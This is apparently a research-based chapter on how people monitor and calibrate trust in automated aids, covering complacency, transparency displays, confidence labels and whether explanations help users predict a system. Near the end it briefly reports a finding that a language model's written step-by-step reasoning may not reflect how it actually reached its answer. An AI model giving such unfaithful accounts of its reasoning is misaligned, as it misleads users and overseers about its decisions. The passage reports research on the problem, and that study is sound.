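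A visible display of the automation's state should make checking easier. Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect monitoring, including workload, reliability, consistency and how noticeable such indicators are. The green light in the flight simulation was a poor indicator because it showed that the automated monitor had found nothing wrong, which a busy participant could easily take to mean that nothing was wrong. Better wording or colours could correct that misunderstanding, but operators would still have to look at the gauges to find a malfunction that the monitor had missed.

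### Why erratic behaviour is a poor remedy

If people monitor changing automation better, a designer might be tempted to make a steady system less steady on purpose. In the flight simulation, this would have helped slightly. The table shows roughly how many of the 16 malfunctions in a block the person and the automated monitor would catch between them, if people catch 32% of the malfunctions that a constant monitor misses and 80% of those that an alternating monitor misses.

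| | Constant 87.5% | Constant 56.25% | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 14 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Left for the person | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Caught by the person | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Total caught | 14.6 | 11.2 | 15.1 |

The alternating monitor leaves slightly fewer malfunctions uncaught than the better constant monitor, but the operator has to deal with more than twice as many monitor failures. This advantage disappears when the automation is more reliable. A monitor that catches 99% of malfunctions would miss 10 out of 1,000, and an operator who catches 32% of those would leave about 7 uncaught. If the designer made that monitor about 31 percentage points worse in every second block, as in the experiment, it would miss about 166, and even an operator who catches 80% of those would leave about 33 uncaught.

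At these detection rates, swings in reliability of this size do more harm than good when the higher level is above about 93.5%. Smaller swings would do less harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep people alert. Deliberate errors also give people good reason to distrust a system, and some would switch it off.

A company can get some of the same benefit without lowering reliability by inserting a few test errors whose consequences it can prevent. For example, it could occasionally show a clerk a wrong address and correct the parcel's label itself if she misses the error. The company should tell clerks that tests occur, but not when, and exclude the test errors from any figures it publishes about the reader.

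### How logs reveal falling checks

Logs should record how people check the system, because results may look normal until a serious failure occurs. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend collecting several measures of an operator in real time and using them to tailor assistance to that person. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for records of checking. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes earlier observations that people may look at automation less when they trust it more, but calls the evidence on trust and attention scarce.

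At the postal company, the most direct measure is the share of readings for which the clerk opens the photograph, which should be calculated separately for printed and handwritten labels. If the reader gets 98% of printed labels right, its 2% failure rate is exactly at the break-even point, so a clerk who stops checking them loses nothing on average. But if it gets only 60% of handwritten labels right, checking one costs 1 unit and saves an average of 20. If the clerk also starts checking a smaller share of handwritten labels, she is becoming complacent.

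The time she takes to accept a reading can also show whether she is checking it. If she begins accepting handwritten addresses faster than anyone could read them, she isn't comparing them with the photograph. In a continuous task such as watching gauges, the equivalent signs are longer gaps between glances and a slower first response to failures.

A fall in the clerk's corrections is harder to interpret, because she also has less to correct when the reader improves. The company can find out whether the reader has improved or the clerk is missing more errors by having someone else check a random sample of parcels. Suppose the sample shows that the reader still gets 6% of addresses wrong, but the clerk now corrects only 2% of parcels, down from 5%. She now catches two out of every six errors, when she used to catch five.

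## What to show the operator while the system works

Operators are more likely to catch an error they can see at a glance than one they have to do a calculation to find. A display that puts a system's reasons next to the evidence for them makes checking easier, so more checks are worth making. In experiments with such displays, operators have usually accepted more good advice and often decided faster, but in the most recent experiments they have not rejected more bad advice.

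### Three levels of transparency

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory applied this idea to displays for intelligent agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some independence. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model has three levels:

- **Level 1** shows the agent's goals and what it is doing or proposing.
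- **Level 2** shows its reasons.
- **Level 3** shows the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

Suppose an operator has to search a stretch of coast as soon as possible, using either a drone or an uncrewed boat. The drone would normally arrive in 22 minutes and the boat in 30, but a thunderstorm on the drone's route will delay it by 14 minutes. An aid leaves the storm out of its calculations and recommends the drone.

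A level 1 display shows the drone as the recommended vehicle and speed as the priority. Both look sensible. To find the mistake, the operator has to notice the storm on her map and work out both arrival times herself.

At level 2, the display also shows that the drone is faster and lists the hazards the aid accounted for. The storm is on the map but not on the list, so the operator can see that the aid didn't account for it, but she can't yet tell whether that matters.

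Level 3 also shows the expected arrival times, 22 minutes for the drone and 30 for the boat. The storm adds 14 minutes to the drone's time, for a total of 36, so she should send the boat. If the storm added only 5 minutes, the drone would still arrive first, and she should accept the recommendation despite the mistake. The display might also warn her that the weather report is four hours old.

Researchers differ in how they divide information between the levels. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), only the level 3 display showed which hazards the aid had considered. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) counted the same information as level 2 in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Two studies that report an effect of "level 3" may therefore have added different information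 to the screen.

### What happens to good and bad advice

The coastal search resembles a task that a research group at the University of Western Australia has used in a series of experiments. Participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles on a map. They compare how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor changes from mission to mission, and participants must also allow for hazards such as rain. An aid recommends one vehicle, and participants accept its advice or choose the other. The aid errs by either missing a hazard or miscalculating its effect.

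Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar task, run by Mercado and colleagues in 2016, in which people managing several uncrewed vehicles used an aid's advice more accurately when its display was more transparent. They also trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found no such gain in accuracy. They varied how much money participants could lose by choosing the wrong vehicle, and let them check the aid's advice with a calculator for a fee. When they could lose more, participants checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency changed neither accuracy nor workload, but with it participants checked less often and no longer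 took extra time over high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues regard the reduction in checking as a benefit, which it was if the display showed participants what they would otherwise have had to calculate. But an operator might also check less because a detailed display looks convincing. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, since an operator who accepts more good advice and more bad advice may still get the same number of decisions right.

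Gegoff and colleagues reported the two kinds of advice separately. They gave 193 people 120 missions each, with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Half the participants saw a medium-transparency display of the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The others saw a high-transparency display, which also showed the hazards behind each score and how much each one changed it. Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the aid's information was accurate.

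On missions where the aid's advice was right, people using the medium-transparency display did worse if the aid was less reliable overall. With the high-transparency display, the aid's reliability made no detectable difference on those missions. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent the disuse caused by an unreliable aid. This is plausible, but they counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also correctly judged whether the information was accurate. Someone who accepted a good recommendation but overlooked a harmless miscalculation was counted as wrong. Such miscalculations were harder to find with the medium-transparency display, so some of the apparent disuse may have been a failure to spot them.

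The results for wrong advice were less encouraging. With the high display, people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the 65% reliable aid but only 65% of the wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid. With the medium display, they rejected 67% of the wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid, so the high display's extra information did not help them catch that aid's rare errors. These percentages are imprecise because the 90% reliable aid gave each person at most 12 pieces of wrong advice.

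In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. The low-transparency display showed only the weight the aid gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, the expected scores and the hazards the aid had accounted for. The aid was right on 75% of missions.

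*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments that made the same comparison, with 73 and 88 students using an 80% reliable aid. The table shows how results changed when participants had the more transparent display.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
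| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 88% to 94%, including the accuracy judgement | No detectable change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73%, not significant | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 88% to 92% | No detectable change | No detectable change | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | Higher | No detectable change | Faster | No detectable change |

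At these rates, participants in the 2024 experiment chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the low display and 86.5% with the high one. They had got about 83% right in 20 practice missions without the aid. The comparison is rough because they probably improved with practice, but it suggests that the aid, which was right less often than they were, may have been of little use until they could see its reasoning.

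### Why wrong advice still gets through

More transparency in the 2024 experiment did help people tell right advice from wrong. Their sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But they also became more willing to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory measures this willingness with a number called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right advice) + z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)]

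A negative c means a bias towards accepting advice. With the more transparent display, c went from −0.25 to −0.39. If c had stayed at −0.25 while d′ rose, the formulas imply that participants would have rejected about five percentage points more of the wrong advice. But the stronger bias cancelled nearly all of that improvement.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm each mistake would do. An operator choosing between two delivery drones may be happy to accept more good advice without catching more errors. If a wrong choice could sink a boat, the designer needs the operator to reject more bad advice.

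A more transparent display can make operators' judgment worse. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the 2024 paper cites, people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at distinguishing it from right advice.

To get a clearer estimate, the 2025 paper combines six experiments in which the Western Australian group compared high with low transparency. On average, with greater transparency, people accepted correct advice more often, had higher sensitivity, trusted the aid more and were more biased towards agreeing with it. They also had a lower workload and made correct decisions faster. Transparency did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. Because the tasks were so similar, this is good evidence about choosing between two vehicles on the advice of an imperfect aid, but it doesn't show that air traffic controllers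 or nurses would respond in the same way.

### Letting operators choose the level

Operators who don't read a detailed display carefully when it is always there might read it more carefully after asking for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments by also giving each participant 50 missions with a choice of low or high transparency.

Participants chose the high level on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, they had to rate each mission's difficulty before choosing. Their ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for missions on which they chose the high level and 3.9 for the others. The money at stake made no detectable difference to their choices. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for the extra information, and 12 asked for it every time.

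Being able to choose the display didn't make people more accurate than either fixed display did, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload. The fixed high display also didn't significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, so these were not ideal conditions for testing whether choosing it would help more. In an earlier experiment described in the 2025 paper, people who could request information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy.

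Operators have to decide whether to look at an aid's reasons before they know whether those reasons are good. They can judge whether a mission looks hard, but the aid may miss a storm on a mission that looks easy. Designers should therefore make information that could reveal a serious error visible by default, and can leave the supporting detail for operators to open.

### Showing how confident the system is

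Confidence information shows an aid's estimate of how likely its current advice is to be right. It overlaps with level 3, but Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) treat it separately because a probability doesn't show how the aid reached its answer.

McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots is the best-known evidence that showing operators a system's current confidence can help them calibrate their trust. The pilots decided how to respond to in-flight icing with advice from an automated aid. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its confidence that changed from case to case. Those who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice.

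The 2024 experiment found no such benefit. About half of the 131 participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, and they knew these labels meant 90% and 60%. They were no more accurate than the participants who saw no labels, and their decision times, workload and trust didn't differ detectably. The labels also didn't make the high-transparency display more useful.

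The two aids differed in how often they were right when their confidence was low. The pilots' aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones. If it had advised on 100 two-option decisions, half of them with low confidence, a pilot who always followed it would have been right about 57 times. A pilot who did the opposite only when its confidence was low would have been right about 82 times. With the 2024 aid, always following the advice would have given 75 right answers, and doing the opposite on low-confidence missions would have given only 65.

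So the pilots could follow a simple rule that worked: disagree when confidence was low. Some of them reported doing this, although it meant rejecting the advice even when it was right. In the 2024 experiment, low confidence was only a reason to examine the mission more closely.

Doing so could still have improved performance. If participants had matched their practice score of 83% whenever the aid was somewhat confident, and followed the aid whenever it was highly confident, they would have got between 86 and 87 missions out of 100 right. They did respond to the labels. When the aid was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice and rejected 74% of its wrong advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of the right advice and rejected 64% of the wrong advice. The labels changed how readily participants accepted advice, but had no detectable effect on how well they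 told right advice from wrong. Since the two labels appeared equally often, their effects roughly cancelled out.

Having other work to do may also affect how much operators benefit from seeing how certain a system is. Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that alarms with several levels of certainty helped people more than on-or-off alarms did. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the participants had another task to do at the same time. An operator too busy to check every case has more use for a quick guide to which ones need checking. But Bartlett and McCarley found in 2017 and 2019 that people deciding whether an image had more blue or orange dots did no better when an aid showed how certain it was, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

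A display can also mislead operators about how much an aid's accuracy varies. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 56 students to use an aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. Half of them saw a confidence figure for each recommendation. The figures had no detectable effect on how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. Students who saw the figures followed 61% of the aid's wrong advice, compared with 51% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

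Pharmer and colleagues made the aid less reliable on harder problems, but the figures on the screen hardly reflected this:

| Problem | Confidence shown | Advice actually right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

A student who believed the display would have thought that even the easiest recommendations had at least a 20% chance of being wrong, although all of them were correct. Its confidence figures put the problems in the right order but were much too low for the easy problems and somewhat too high for the hard ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this confidence display than against confidence displays in general. It was also small, and the data on how often students followed the aid overall were only about three times as likely if the display had no effect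 as if it had one.

In another experiment in the same paper, 72 students learned before they started that the aid took account of the rule that ships should normally turn right and pass behind each other. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, and Pharmer and colleagues think the explanation made them more willing to follow it than students in an earlier study. However, the paper gives the earlier figure as 48% in one place and 63% in another, and the earlier aid had not taken the rule into account. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the students steered more safely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an explanation beforehand works better than live confidence figures.

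### When more information makes things worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that a little information about an agent's reasoning could be better than a lot. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to change its route when an agent suggested an alternative. In the first experiment, they had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning discouraged complacency, but adding information that participants found ambiguous encouraged it again, worsened their performance and made their trust less well calibrated.

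Ambiguous information adds work because the operator has to interpret it before she can use it. Suppose a convoy display gives "possible ambush, reported two hours ago" as the reason for a detour. If the operator doesn't know whether such reports are still useful after two hours, the report's age gives her more to think about without helping her decide. Accepting the detour may then be easiest. A display that showed "report expired" would be more useful than one that showed only the time.

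In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, participants had information about both the current and the alternative route. This time, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, perhaps because participants could compare the routes themselves. Designers should make sure operators can see the facts they need to judge a recommendation before adding an explanation of it.

Where the information appears matters too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes experiments in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in simulated nuclear plants. In the first two experiments, displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported a lower workload. In the third experiment, automation ran the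 whole plant and operators could follow its activity on separate screens. They were no better at dealing with failures, and they detected fewer problems in the plant. The separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant, although the automation was also more complex than in the first two experiments.

### Why reviews reach different conclusions

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, the oldest from 2014. They found that performance tended to improve with more transparency, but the results depended on the operator's job. In six experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals. Three found that with more transparency, people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, a better result than the Western Australian group has obtained since. None found a change in workload, and the results for decision time were mixed.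 In five experiments, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, and they also tended to do better with more transparency. In the other six, people only watched, and the results showed no clear pattern.

The review counts how many experiments found an effect but doesn't calculate the effect's average size, because some of the original papers reported too little about their results. It therefore counts experiments with 10 participants the same way as experiments with up to 176, though a small experiment that found no effect may have missed one. At least 12 of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task.

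In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies, covering both normal operation and automation failures. According to Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, it shows that transparency makes people more accurate, faster and more dependent on automation. Pharmer and colleagues call the gain in accuracy large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion. Rajabiyazdi, also in 2023, could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

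These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Failing to establish an average benefit is different from showing that there is none, and the average depends on which studies a reviewer includes. Sargent and colleagues counted quite different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. Van de Merwe and colleagues included only experiments that measured situation awareness, workload or performance in safety-critical settings. The result also depends on which outcome is measured, as the Western Australian experiments show a benefit for accepting right advice but none for rejecting wrong advice.

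The remaining problem is that the true effect differs from study to study, which is called heterogeneity. Suppose 16 experiments of equal size, each with a standard error of 0.3, find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. If transparency has the same effect in every study, the standard error of the average is 0.3/√16, or 0.075, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45, which is clear evidence of a benefit.

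Now suppose that the true effects vary, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average becomes

√(0.3² + 0.6²)/√16 ≈ 0.17

and the confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.63. The average improvement is the same, but a careful reviewer could no longer rule out an average effect of zero. If the true effects followed a bell curve around 0.3, transparency would make performance worse in about 31% of settings.

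The variation between studies matters more to a designer than the average. A designer building a display for choosing between vehicles can expect operators to accept more good advice, because several experiments with that task have found this effect. There is much less reason to expect a benefit from a separate screen that explains how automation runs a power station.

### What to display first

The experiments don't show which piece of information is most useful. All 17 in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared displays that differed in the total amount of information, so any of the additions could have produced a benefit. Designers have to rank the items partly by which errors each would reveal.

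The display should show the system's current state first, including whether its inputs are working. If the system has switched to a fallback mode, as the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver did, every other figure on the screen may be misleading.

Operators also need to see which facts the system has used, marked as close as possible to where those facts are displayed. In the coastal search, the display could colour the hazards on the map that the aid has allowed for and leave the rest grey. The operator could then spot a grey storm on the recommended route without comparing the map with a list. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants decided faster partly because the display used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text.

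The third thing to show is each option's expected outcome, in units the operator cares about. If she sees arrival times of 22 and 30 minutes, she can work out whether an error would change the decision, which she couldn't do from overall scores of 0.74 and 0.68.

The designer can add the system's confidence to the display last, unless operators are too busy to check each case. A confidence figure is worth showing when a low one should change what the operator does, and the operator should know what to do differently. Before showing the figures, the designer should compare them with how often the system is right on cases with known answers. If the advice is right every time the figure is 75%, the figure is too low and needs correcting.

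To find out whether an item helps, the designer can remove it for some operators and compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. If neither rate differs, and operators who see the item don't decide faster or find the work easier, it probably isn't helping.

### Signs of overload and uncritical acceptance

An operator with too much to read may take longer over routine decisions or miss events elsewhere on the screen. Questionnaires can help identify the cause. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people reported a higher workload with a more transparent display, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. Eye-tracking is harder to interpret. In another experiment, people's eyes rested longer on a more transparent display, which could mean that they were struggling or reading carefully. If they also miss more events elsewhere, the display is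 probably taking up too much of their attention.

Operators who accept advice uncritically may look efficient because they decide quickly, rarely open the supporting detail and rate the system highly for trust and ease of use. Speed alone doesn't show that they are uncritical, since participants in the 2024 experiment became both faster and more accurate with the better display. The warning sign is that operators decide just as quickly when the display contains a visible error, such as a storm that the aid has ignored, which should make anyone reading the display at least pause.

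A designer can use two kinds of planted error in a simulator to test whether operators understand the display and whether they trust it too much. In the first, a storm appears on the map, but the aid hasn't allowed for it. An operator who accepts the recommendation has either not read the display or not understood it, and a clearer layout may help. In the second, the storm is missing from the map too, and the only sign of it is a radio call from a fishing boat. An operator who catches the first error but ignores the radio is reading the display carefully but trusting it too much. More detail on the screen won't help her, because the system doesn't have the information she needs.

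## Whether explanations help users predict the system

An explanation might help an operator predict the system's next recommendation as well as judge the current one, if she can learn from it how the system works. Suppose an email program moves a message to the spam folder and highlights the word "invoice" as the reason. The user may feel that she understands the filter, but she may still not know what it will do with a real invoice from her plumber, because the highlight doesn't show how the filter weighs that word against a familiar sender.

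A tester can check whether explanations help users predict a message filter by showing each user 20 messages with the filter's decisions and explaining those decisions to only some of the users. The tester then shows everyone 20 new messages, asks where the filter will put each one, and compares their answers with what it does, which measures actual predictability. Finally, the users rate how predictable they find the filter, which measures perceived predictability.

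The new messages need to include many that the filter gets wrong. If it sorts 95% of them correctly, a user who can recognise spam will predict 95% of its decisions by assuming it is always right. If it gets half wrong, the user will predict only 50% that way.

### A questionnaire for perceived predictability

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire for the second half of this test. They first asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. From further interviews and the theory of uncertainty, they identified three facets:

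- **Epistemic predictability** is how far a user feels she has seen enough of the system to predict it. It can grow with experience.
- **Aleatory predictability** is how regular the system's behaviour seems. Experience can't remove real randomness, so someone who knows everything about a die still can't predict the next roll.
- **Effective predictability** is the overall feeling of being able to predict the system.

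The researchers wrote 60 statements and cut them to six with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their score.

| Facet | Statement |
|---|---|
| Effective | The system behaves in a predictable manner. |
| Effective | I can tell which responses the system will likely give. |
| Epistemic | I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves. |
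| Epistemic | Based on past system responses, I know the responses the system will likely give me. |
| Aleatory | I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. |
| Aleatory | There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior. |

In the trial, people saw examples from a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Average scores were about 2 points lower when its decisions looked random than when they followed a clear pattern, so people noticed the randomness and their questionnaire answers reflected it. Correlations between the three facet scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.90, so a designer will usually learn little from the separate facets and can use the overall score.

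The statement about reasons is a problem in tests of explanations because an explanation gives users reasons, so they may agree with the statement more even if they can't predict the system any better. If that rating alone rose by one point, the overall score would rise by 0.17. Testers can guard against this by also reporting the average of the other five statements.

### Predicting a restaurant-review classifier

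Schuff and colleagues then ran the full test with another 200 people and a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program gives each word a score and labels a review positive if the scores add up to more than zero. It handles negation badly, so it labels "Not bad!" as negative. It correctly labels "I do not like it!" as negative, but labels "I don't like it!" as positive.

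There were eight groups of 25. Six used the ordinary classifier and saw either no explanation, a heatmap that highlighted the most important words, or a bar chart of the same information. Half of these six groups could also type in their own sentences and see the results. The other two groups saw no explanations and used a classifier with medium or high random noise in its word scores.

Each participant saw 20 examples, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. They then predicted its decisions on 20 new sentences and filled in the questionnaires. The table shows estimates from the study's statistical models, which adjust for other differences between participants.

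| Change to the system | Correct predictions | Perceived predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | Fell by about 15 to 17 percentage points | No detectable change |
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | No detectable change | Rose by about 0.3 points out of 7 |

Randomness made the classifier harder to predict, but people didn't perceive it as less predictable. The choice of picture affected only how predictable the classifier seemed. The simple correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was 0.05 (95% confidence interval about −0.09 to 0.19). Even at the top of that range, people's ratings would account for less than 4% of the variation in their success at predicting the classifier.

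People noticed randomness in the coloured shapes but not in the reviews. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants had their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the classifier. They would have had no such opinion about whether a red square belongs in class A. Participants also had few chances to see the same review get different labels, because only a few of the 20 examples were repeats. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a familiar subject, and never asks the same question twice, is in much the same position.

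The result for explanations is less certain. Compared with no explanation, the heatmap raised correct predictions by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a gain of about 11 points. The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The heatmap showed how much each word mattered but not in which direction, so a participant could see that "not" was important without learning that it always counted against the restaurant.

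The heatmap's advantage in perceived predictability seems to have depended on how people used the system. Among participants who typed in their own sentences, the heatmap's estimated rating was slightly lower than the bar chart's. Typing in sentences had no detectable effect on correct predictions, although about a fifth of the people who had that option never used it.

The participants were all online workers, and each used one simple classifier for one session. Nobody who used a noisy classifier saw explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations would have revealed the randomness. The researchers chose a simple classifier so that the highlighted words would be the real reasons for its decisions. Explanations from a language model may be less faithful. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites 2023 work by Turpin, which found that the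 reasoning a language model writes out step by step may not reflect how it reached its answer. Users could learn the wrong rule from such an explanation.

### Why trusting users predicted worse

People who found the review classifier more predictable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56). But in the researchers' model of correct predictions, people who trusted it more were worse at predicting its output.

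The choice of sentences probably explains much of this. The classifier mislabelled about half of the 20 new sentences, so a participant who trusted it to label them as she would have done would have predicted only about half of its decisions correctly. A participant who had noticed that it mishandled "not" could do better. If this is right, the trusting participants did worse because they overestimated this classifier, and trust would not make people worse at predicting one that was usually correct.

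The analysis used a generalised additive model, which can fit curves as well as straight lines and estimates each factor's contribution with the others held constant. Among people with similar trust, prediction time and other factors in the model, those who felt better able to predict the classifier did predict it moderately better after all (p = 0.01).

This is compatible with a simple correlation close to zero, because trust can hide the relationship. Suppose that trust has a correlation of −0.2 with correct predictions. If P is perceived predictability, C is correct predictions and T is trust, the correlation between P and C with trust held constant is

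(r<sub>PC</sub> − r<sub>PT</sub> × r<sub>TC</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − r<sub>PT</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>TC</sub>²)]

People who feel able to predict the classifier also tend to trust it (r = 0.56), and those who trust it more tend to predict it less well (r = −0.2). As a result, feeling able to predict the classifier has a correlation of only 0.05 with predicting it correctly. Controlling for trust raises this correlation to about 0.20.

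Schuff and colleagues contrast their result with those of two 2020 studies. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how well they could predict the system, and Buçinca and colleagues found the same for ratings of trust. The 2026 result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

### Showing people the whole model

A highlighted word explains one decision, so the user still has to work out the general rule. A designer could instead show users the rule. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

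In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a model that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the two versions almost always gave the same answer. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

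People who could see inside the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. Transparency can therefore make a system more predictable when users can apply what they see. But people who could see inside the eight-feature model predicted its outputs worst, behind even those who saw no amounts. Eight amounts were evidently too many to combine mentally, and they may have distracted people from what they had learned in practice.

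Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying its predictions than by adjusting them. Those who saw inside the two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than those who used the eight-feature model without seeing inside it. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

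The last apartment was made up and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd combination, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the amounts corrected it less than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, where 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high.

A user can know a model's rule without knowing which cases it gets wrong, because anticipating an error requires knowing both what the model will do and what the right answer is. A participant could work out that three bathrooms would add $1.05 million without asking whether anyone would pay that for a one-bedroom apartment.

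Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had overloaded people, and their last two experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that an apartment was unusual. The note almost eliminated the difference between those who could see inside the model and those who couldn't.

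### Explanations that make people agree

Several earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they compared, the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Like User A, those people could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often.

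For a better test, the researchers used AI systems about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and, for the questions, a short argument that one of the researchers had written based on a textbook.

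People working alone were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law-school questions.

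These effects can easily cancel out. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews and wrong on 8. If explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42, a fall of 10.5 points on the other 8 would cancel the gain.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

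The researchers also tried showing explanations for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve, possibly because they doubted the AI without knowing the right answer themselves.

People's opinions of the explanations again poorly reflected how much the explanations helped. On the law-school questions, 63% of participants with this kind of explanation said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ detectably (p = 0.87).

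### What the averages show

Two meta-analyses are broader, but neither measures whether explanations help people predict a system. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their text. "Weak" is more accurate, since explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied enough between studies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere between about 0 and 0.4.

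These studies measured trust without comparing it with what the systems could do, so even a strong correlation would not show that explanations improve calibration.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies that measured whether people chose correctly between options. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In a task like the beer reviews, where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, that second difference would be less than half a percentage point.

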